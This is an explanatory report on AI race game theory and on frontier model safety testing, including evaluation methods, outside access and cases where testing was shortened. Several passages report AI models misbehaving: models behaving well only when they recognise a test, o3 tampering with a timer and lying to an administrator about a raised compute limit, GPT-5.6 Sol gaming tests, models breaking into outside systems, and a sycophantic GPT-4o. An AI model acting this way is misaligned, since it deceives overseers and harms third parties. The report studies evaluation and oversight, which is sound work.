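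| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Each game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2. If the two players were level, they split the prize. But a setback could make a player lose everything they had earned in the race, and only a player who won or tied faced this risk. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

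The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates were almost identical, at about 56% from the second round onwards. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

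Participants in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, at 64%. The researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and the difference was not statistically significant in their main regressions, which covered 338 participants.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. After a rival had chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it in the next round were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on how the researchers set up the main regressions. In a different type of regression, which they had planned in advance, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

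The paper also reports that people took more risks when they were behind, as its title says, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the most detailed version of the main regression, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but this result was only just significant. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. Position is also hard to separate from habit, because players who often choose Unsafe tend to be ahead.

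The experiment suggests that unsafe behaviour can spread from one competitor to another, even among people with no special liking for risk. It cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone, because every participant had a rival. The stakes were a few pounds, and the players were not executives who answer to staff, customers and regulators.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for the human players. Most of the models repeated a few patterns of play, whereas people varied widely. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's records of play, however, fit none of the common patterns.

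The researchers also checked whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the result of a move correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with code letters. These results provide little evidence about how AI companies would behave, and they are a reason for caution about using language models in place of people in this kind of study.

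### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In the experiment, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe than Safe, whatever the other player does. Two players who both choose Unsafe also get 2 points each, while two who both choose Safe get only 1 each. Game theorists call this a deadlock, because the players have no reason to want a joint agreement to be safe. People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player also does better by defecting, but both would be better off if neither did.

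The setbacks change the comparison. A game lasts nine rounds on average, so two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each: half the prize plus nine. Two who always choose Unsafe would get 68 each if nothing went wrong, but each may lose it all. Using formulas from Fernández Domingos and Han, the expected totals are as follows, with a 30% case added for illustration:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
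|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, the game is still a deadlock. At 30%, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because Unsafe has the higher payoff whether the rival is safe or unsafe, but both players would do better if they could agree to be safe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for maximum risks between about 13% and 51%, and none of the three groups in the experiment fell in that range.

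At 60% and 90%, a player earns more by matching a rival who always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe. This is a coordination game, like the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where either racing or pacing can last.

The totals assume that players never switch between Safe and Unsafe, though in the experiment they could. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe just once, win by half a step and face little risk of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han show that this restores the incentive to choose Unsafe, so always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At the 90% level, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they compare is to begin with Safe and then copy the rival.

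*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion with the model on which the experiment is based. In this version, companies imitate whichever strategy is earning more. When the final prize is very large and skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, private and common interests conflict only if the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Below that range, the companies as a group do better by being unsafe, and above it they choose safety without outside pressure. This comparison counts only the companies' own payoffs, so regulation could still be useful when the risk to outsiders is high.

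The distinction affects what an agreement between companies would need. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by breaking its promise even if it is sure the others will keep theirs, so the agreement needs penalties. In a coordination game, a company wants to keep its promise as long as it trusts the others to keep theirs, so reliable inspections might be enough. Which game describes AI companies depends on how likely they think a disaster is, how much of the harm they would bear themselves, and how much they would gain by getting ahead. The companies probably disagree about all three.

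### What the models leave out

None of these models includes customers who prefer a safer product. In the 2013 model, safety only lowers a developer's score. If customers rewarded safety enough to offset half of that loss, cutting safety by 0.2 would raise a developer's score by 0.1 instead of 0.2. With two developers who know nothing about each other's capability, μ at 1 and maximum enmity, halving the gain in this way would lower the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. If customers offset the whole loss, developers would have no reason to cut safety in order to win.

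This is a best case, because customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. They also have less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect other people, such as a classmate shown in a fake sexual picture.

Gan also leaves income from customers out of the developers' payoff, although they use much of their computing power to serve customers. Under his common rule, they would serve customers for almost six years while hardly improving their models. Whether they could afford that depends on prices, costs and foreign competitors, which he does not include.

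The models are also mainly about disasters far worse than most product failures. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster wipes out both companies' profits, so each has a strong reason to care about the danger it creates. An ordinary fault, such as a chatbot giving false medical advice, mostly hurts users and perhaps the company that sold it, and rivals may even gain customers.

The models also do not describe how a company finds out how safe its product is. Armstrong and colleagues let each developer choose its exact chance of causing a disaster, but a real developer has to estimate that chance from tests.

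## What testing before release involves and how long it takes

To estimate how dangerous or unreliable a model is, a developer works through a series of steps, from deciding which failures are unacceptable to deciding whether to launch. More computers or staff can speed up some of these steps, but they do much less to shorten the repeated cycle of finding a fault, fixing it and testing again. Developers rarely publish dates for their internal tests, so most evidence on timing comes from the periods when they gave outside testers access.

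### Deciding what counts as failure

Before testing starts, a developer works out how a model could cause severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the model would need stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in the policies of nine out of 12 companies. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools they had in 2021. A company deploying a model usually plans for more ordinary failures. An airline might decide that its chatbot must never invent a discount or reveal another passenger's booking.

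Setting thresholds need not delay a launch, because a company can do it long before the model is ready and reuse them for the next one. Extra computers do not speed up this step. If the thresholds are vague, though, people may disagree about whether a model has crossed them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also said they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then.

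### Measuring what the model can do

In automated tests, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, and a program or another model grades the results. The developer can then compare the scores with its thresholds. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos 5.1's scores on 212 of these tests with METR (2026). More chips shorten this step because separate tasks can run at the same time, but they don't shorten a single task that takes an agent ten hours.

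Writing good tests takes longer, and models become too capable for the tests to measure. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities and concluded that it would have to develop more hard tasks to do so. Harder tests can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test, built on serious software flaws that nobody has published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp's chief executive says he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

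A model may score low because it can't do a task or because the testers gave it poor instructions. Testers try to bring out its full abilities by improving the instructions, adding tools and removing the training that makes it refuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding software.

The result is an estimate of the most the model can do, and it may depend heavily on human judgement. One of METR's measures is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. More chips would have allowed more test runs, but a person would still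 have had to decide what counted as cheating.

### Attacking the model and its safeguards

In red-teaming, specialists in fields such as biology or computer security try to get the model to do harm. They give the developer a record of each attack that worked and a judgement of how serious it is. A larger team can cover more subjects at once, but testers often get the idea for one attack from the one before, so some of the work has to be done in sequence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually lack the time to design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong.

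Some tests also need ordinary people. In an uplift trial, novices attempt part of a dangerous project with or without the model's help, and researchers compare the results. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If each participant works for two days, the trial takes at least two days, and recruiting more people makes the result more precise but doesn't shorten the trial.

The testers then switch on the safeguards and repeat the attacks to measure how many get through. They also measure how many harmless requests the filters block by mistake. A developer needs results with the safeguards both on and off because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model that looks harmless behind its filters may be dangerous once users find a way around them. Computers can replay known attacks quickly, but nobody can predict how long it will take to find a new one.

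### What outside evaluators need

External evaluators need access to the model, information about it, and time. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for the first two:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Basic facts, such as a list of the safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
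| 2 | See some of the internal calculations and retrain the model on chosen data | How the company ran its own tests, with sample sizes | Large jumps in ability |
| 3 | See and alter all of the internal calculations | Full internal test reports and red-teaming records | Models whose release depends on the results |

Deeper access to a model lets evaluators find abilities they would miss by only asking it questions. It also increases the risk that trade secrets or ways around the safeguards will leak. Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit that risk by keeping the model on their own servers and having evaluators work through a controlled connection or on site.

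The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less time. METR says, in a note reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that it got an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release. Two of the longest periods on record were for broader METR studies, not pre-release tests of a single model. One was METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the other was for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

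| Subject | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, early version | One week before release | Longterm Wiki |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | METR |
| Risks from AI agents inside four developers | One month | METR |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | METR |

Even these figures can overstate how much testing took place. According to Axios, evaluators often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its cap on requests. A developer could fix that by giving them more computing power, but new experiments are harder to supply. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes a system card according to which Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

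In the earlier example of Anthropic, a delay of twenty business days, or four weeks, would mean about $260 million in lost sales. The company can avoid some of that loss by letting outsiders test the model while its own staff are still working on it. But the model may then change so much that the outsiders will have tested a different version from the one customers get.

### Why fixing faults sets the pace

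Engineers first have to reproduce a reported fault and find its cause. They can then change the model's instructions, adjust a filter or train the model further. New instructions may take minutes to write, whereas further training takes longer and can unintentionally change other behaviour, as it did when researchers trained models to sound warmer. The retest therefore has to cover much more than the original fault.

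Suppose a full round of tests takes five working days, and diagnosing and fixing a fault takes three. If the first two rounds reveal serious faults and the third is clean, the work takes 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 = 21 working days. Enough chips to finish each round in one day would cut the total to nine days, six of them spent on repairs. More engineers could repair several known faults at once, but they could not start on a fault caused by the first repair until that repair had been made.

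The company could save time by repeating only the tests that seem relevant to each change. Makers of ordinary software routinely do this because they can often trace which parts of a program a change affects. With an AI model, it is much harder to know which tests are safe to skip.

Nobody knows at the start how many rounds of testing a model will need. A company that promises a launch date therefore limits the number of rounds before it has seen the results.

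Developers can write most of the system card while the tests run, because it compiles results that already exist. More writers may help a little, but the final results and approvals come last. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could edit the summary that METR (2026) wrote for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR posted that summary on its own website on 9 November, by which time it had finished a deeper study of Anthropic. The observations in the summary dated from 23 September.

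Finally, the people responsible compare the results with the thresholds and decide whether to release the model. The meeting may take an hour, but if they send the model back for repairs, another round of testing begins. In December 2025, nine of the 12 policies that METR studied set out conditions for stopping a release.

### How much a clean test proves

If a model is tested in *n* conversations and never fails, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A model that fails in a share *p* of conversations has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing all *n* without a failure. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At any higher rate, at least one conversation would probably have failed.

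After 10,000 test conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a product that handles 10 million conversations a day would fail in 3,000 of them. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million conversations without a failure, which equals three days of customer use.

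A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 15,800 conversations to support the same claim. If engineers fix the fault by retraining the model, the earlier conversations were with the old model, so strictly the tester has to start counting again from zero.

Tests of agents are often much smaller, because each run can involve hours of work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of these runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. Forty-three runs were plenty to reveal behaviour that common, but they would have had only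 a 35% chance of revealing something that happens once in 100 runs. Even if all 43 runs had been clean, the true failure rate could still plausibly have been as high as about 7%.

Testers can learn more from the same number of tests by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns a medical emergency, and the model passes 10,000 tests that simulate such emergencies. With 10,000 real emergencies a day, the estimated upper limit is three failures a day, compared with 3,000 if the tests had been drawn from all conversations. This estimate holds only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, and the tests don't measure how the model handles the other 999 conversations in every 1,000.

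### When tests differ from real use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every trial is independent and resembles real use. If 10,000 test conversations consist of 100 questions, each worded in 100 slightly different ways, a model that handles one wording of a question may well handle the others. In the worst case, the tester has only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

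The grader can also miss failures. If it catches half of them, a clean result supports a limit of only 6/*n*.

Testing is harder when a model can recognise tests, because it may behave well only when it appears to be under test. If it recognised nine tests in ten and always behaved well in those, only 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations would show how it behaves outside tests, and the limit would rise from 3,000 failures a day to 30,000. If it recognised every test, the tests would set no limit, however many the company ran.

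Testers do not know that proportion for real models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests for similar conduct. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated. Good scores alone cannot settle this, because either could produce them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

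Models can also misread a test. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game an Apollo Research test for deliberate underperformance. In about 70% of the samples where it did so, it was completely wrong about what the test measured. Its tactics failed in those cases, but the results still did not show how it would have behaved if it had not been trying to please or outwit a tester.

Evaluators can estimate how likely a rare failure is without waiting for it to happen. Charnock and colleagues note that these estimates are more accurate when evaluators can see the probability a model gives to each possible next piece of text than when they sample answers. For instance, evaluators can calculate that a certain harmful reply has a one-in-a-million chance, even if it never appears in the test.

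A statistician can then extrapolate, much as engineers estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. Suppose the most dangerous request in a typical batch of 100 has a one-in-10-million chance of getting a harmful reply. In batches of 1,000 the chance is one in a million, and in batches of 10,000 it is one in 100,000. If the pattern continued, the most dangerous of 10 million requests would have a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply.

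The forecast could fail if the trend changes beyond the range of the test, or if real users make requests unlike any in the test. The method also suits short replies better than agents, which can reach the same harmful result through many different sequences of actions. A company can use it to find where a small test makes a product look safer than it is, but a reassuring forecast is less reliable.

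### What an outside review can conclude

Outside reviewers can also examine the developer's reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend.

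Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

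This kind of reassurance becomes less reliable as models become more capable. The review also appeared three months after the date it covered, too late to affect the release of models already in use. It was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions when Anthropic checked it.

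In an earlier review with a similar outcome, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and the model's record since release supported it, but it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

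Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to own no shares in the company they assess. But evaluators still depend on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side."

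Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. She considers companies' current safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Her proposal conflicts with commercial secrecy, which was Anthropic's reason for its redactions in METR's 11-week study.

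### Testing during training

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during OpenAI's safety testing. Axios reports that the models acted autonomously. Deciding not to release the models could not have prevented the harm, because it happened before release.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to it. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. The fourth, from January, came to light only in August because the first search had missed a set of records. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review 9.2 million of them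 more closely. It found no other cases as serious.

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, concludes that outside testing should begin while a model is still in training, because he thinks a capable model with bad aims will do harm during training or internal tests. Developers can save copies of the model at intervals, test each one and stop if it crosses a threshold. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In December 2025, eight of the 12 policies in METR's comparison had conditions for halting development.

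Earlier testing may also save time, because engineers who find a fault halfway through training can correct it before weeks of further work build on it. OpenAI missed that chance with its models' tendency to mention goblins.

Developers who test unfinished versions of a model still need to test the finished one, because later training can add abilities or undo a fix. Testing many unfinished versions takes up chips that could be used for training, and each test needs secure containment. Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders.

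Acting on test results can also slow development. After the 2026 incidents, according to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A delay at that stage also postpones the launch, but it comes before the company has a finished model to sell.

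## Where testing was shortened and what was missed

Most of what outsiders know about shortened testing comes from employees and testers who spoke to reporters, often anonymously. The rest comes from system cards, the documents developers publish with a model to report its tests, but only a minority of these give dates. OpenAI appears in these accounts more than any other developer, which could mean that it shortened testing more or only that more of its staff spoke to reporters.

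### GPT-4o's week of tests

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A Washington Post investigation found that OpenAI compressed the framework's tests into a single week. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

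A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took a week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had spent the previous few weeks on dry runs and had scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

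This case is stronger than most that rest on anonymous sources because both sides agree that the tests took a week, though they disagree about whether that was enough. Good preparation can fit the same tests into fewer days, but it helps less with interpreting the results. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leadership, that it would have limited time to review them.

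OpenAI also planned to fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the tests turned up anything alarming. This was a sensible precaution, because a bad result would not delay the launch. But the plan could help only with faults that showed up within the week.

GPT-4o was also tested outside that week. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by miclchen, red-teamers had access to successive versions from early March to late June. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May and about six weeks after it. A count of the serious faults they found only in those last six weeks would be direct evidence of what OpenAI missed by launching when it did.

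The Post did not report any harm that the shortened tests had missed, and employees had expected the model to pass. But other former staff said the company often rushed. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

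### From six months to a few days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to the Investing.com article *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. In Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) linked the cuts to fears of an arms race. Semafor and the many other outlets that repeated the story all drew on the same eight people, so their agreement adds no evidence.

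OpenAI responded that it used automated tools and tested models in nearly final form. When Obsolete, an AI newsletter, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

Automation can make up for some of the lost testing time, but it replaces repetitive testing much better than exploratory testing. Suppose 20 people each test a model in 40 conversations a day for six months, or about 125 working days. They would hold 100,000 conversations, which a program could run in a day with enough chips. Cutting testing time by 95% therefore need not cut the evidence by 95%. But the program covers only the kinds of question that someone thought to include, while a person who gets a strange answer can spend days finding out why.

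The six-month and few-day figures are also not directly comparable. According to miclchen, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, but did not state how long each had access. And many later models were more similar to their predecessors, which gives testers a head start.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, five days after the Financial Times report. According to OpenAI's system card, METR's work on the models spanned 15 days, while miclchen writes that METR's own report gives three weeks. Both periods are longer than the Financial Times's sources described, but those sources were not describing METR's testing, so the accounts do not necessarily conflict. City AM also reports that some researchers claim OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. The system card shows that OpenAI did test for these risks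 and gave government institutes in the United States and Britain early access to do the same, but it cannot establish whether those tests were rigorous.

METR tested earlier versions of the two models, as it had with GPT-4.5. As a group, OpenAI's assessors received both early versions and the final candidates. An early version is a fair substitute for the final one only if little changes afterwards, and outsiders can rarely judge that because they don't know what the developer changed.

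Even these short tests found faults. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts at tasks, for instance by tampering with the timer that measured how fast its code ran. Apollo Research gave the model a computing allowance of 100 credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had kept to the original limit. Apollo still thought it unlikely that either model's scheming would cause a catastrophe.

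### Missing and late reports

In the same week of April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The company said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, add that other companies had published reports months after a launch or not at all, but do not name the companies or count the cases. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told them that a pattern was emerging of launches without the promised documentation.

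OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly and not written up the results, so the missing report does not prove that it skipped any tests. But without the report, a business that wanted to build on the model had to trust OpenAI or repeat the testing itself, and outsiders lost a way of finding out whether testing times were falling.

Outside evaluators' reports could be late too. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its GPT-4o report as published on 7 August 2024, 12 weeks after the model launched. METR's report on Claude 3.7 came out more than a month after the model, but its report on GPT-5 appeared on launch day, so the delays did not grow steadily worse.

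In its updated framework, OpenAI also openly dropped pre-release tests of whether a model could manipulate people, for example to swing an election. The company said it would address that danger through its terms of service and by monitoring use. An AI safety researcher outside the company defended the change to Goldman and Kahn, saying that persuasion is hard to measure before release. If so, OpenAI might not have learned much from the test, but monitoring finds a problem only after users have met it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to a different change, which removed the requirement for safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose).

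### The update that flattered users

The best-documented testing failure involved the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI published a detailed account of it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

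The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on expert testing | Whether the model's behaviour felt right in use | Some testers found it slightly off, mainly in tone and style |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious people, plus questions about topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
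| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The user trial was a poor check for flattery because engineers had both trained and judged the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial, so the fault looks like an improvement.

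OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of that work was yet part of the launch process. The company had tests for fabricated answers and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. The only warning therefore came from the experts, whose unease was too vague to outweigh the good numbers.

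The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger. OpenAI's account does not estimate how many people received harmful advice or acted on it.

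Haste explains only part of this failure. Another week of the same tests would almost certainly have given the same reassuring results. Pausing to find out what was bothering the experts, then adding a test for flattery, might have helped. OpenAI has since added such a test and said it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to have volunteers try some updates before everyone else.

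The company does not mention a deadline or a rival in its account. This is only weak evidence that it faced no such pressure, since a company would rather admit to a gap in its tests than to rushing. Its admission that it overruled its testers is more credible because it makes the company look bad.

Competition may also have contributed in another way, because a company that needs to keep its users has good reason to train its product to please them and to trust a trial in which they are pleased. This pressure would have distorted the tests even if OpenAI had spent much longer on them.

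### How much time testers have had since

METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before launch, and spent three weeks evaluating it. Among recent models, this is the longest access period in miclchen's list, which runs to April 2026. The following entries from the list show how much the time varied:

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
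| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures do not show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks in less than a year, then fell to two weeks. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models did fall, but two launches are too few to establish a trend. Comparisons between testers are even less reliable because SecureBio's biology tests may need less time than METR's work with agents.

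The list leaves out every model whose developer gave no figure, and miclchen, who compiled it with the help of an AI model, checked only some of the entries. Newer reports don't always include a figure either. METR's account of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 describes what OpenAI provided but not for how many days.

The clearest loss was Apollo Research's missing assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody knows whether the experiments Apollo had no time to develop would have found anything. The shortage of time clearly reduced the evidence available, but any effect on users is harder to establish. Low scores from a short test are also harder to trust because, as Charnock and colleagues note, they may reflect inadequate testing.

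In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name the testers or the developers involved. The three working days given for testing Claude Opus 4.6 fit their complaint, but very short tests were not new, since testing of o1-preview was limited to six days.

Testers' public complaints could overstate the problem, since longer access would make their work easier and more influential, or understate it, since developers may not invite back a tester who complains too loudly. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks the short periods, limited access and costly tests all result from developers' freedom to decide who gets access.

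Some developers also seem unwilling to pay for better tests. When EquiStamp brought up the cost of buying unpublished software flaws for its harder hacking test, one developer replied that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would be cheaper, but it would move the test from a closed laboratory onto other people's computers.

Developers can also control what evaluators publish. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies supply access and computing credit. Under METR's agreement with OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR published an earlier report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on similar terms. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, but that the public should not treat such an evaluation as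 robust oversight.

### Faults that more time would not have caught

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the longest tasks the model could complete therefore depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. When METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because discarding those attempts left several of the most informative tasks with no data.

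METR would have learned little more by running the same tasks for another month, because the model would have kept cheating. It needed tasks that the model could not exploit. Such tasks take time to build, but they can be built before a model arrives. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based mainly on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend in ability.

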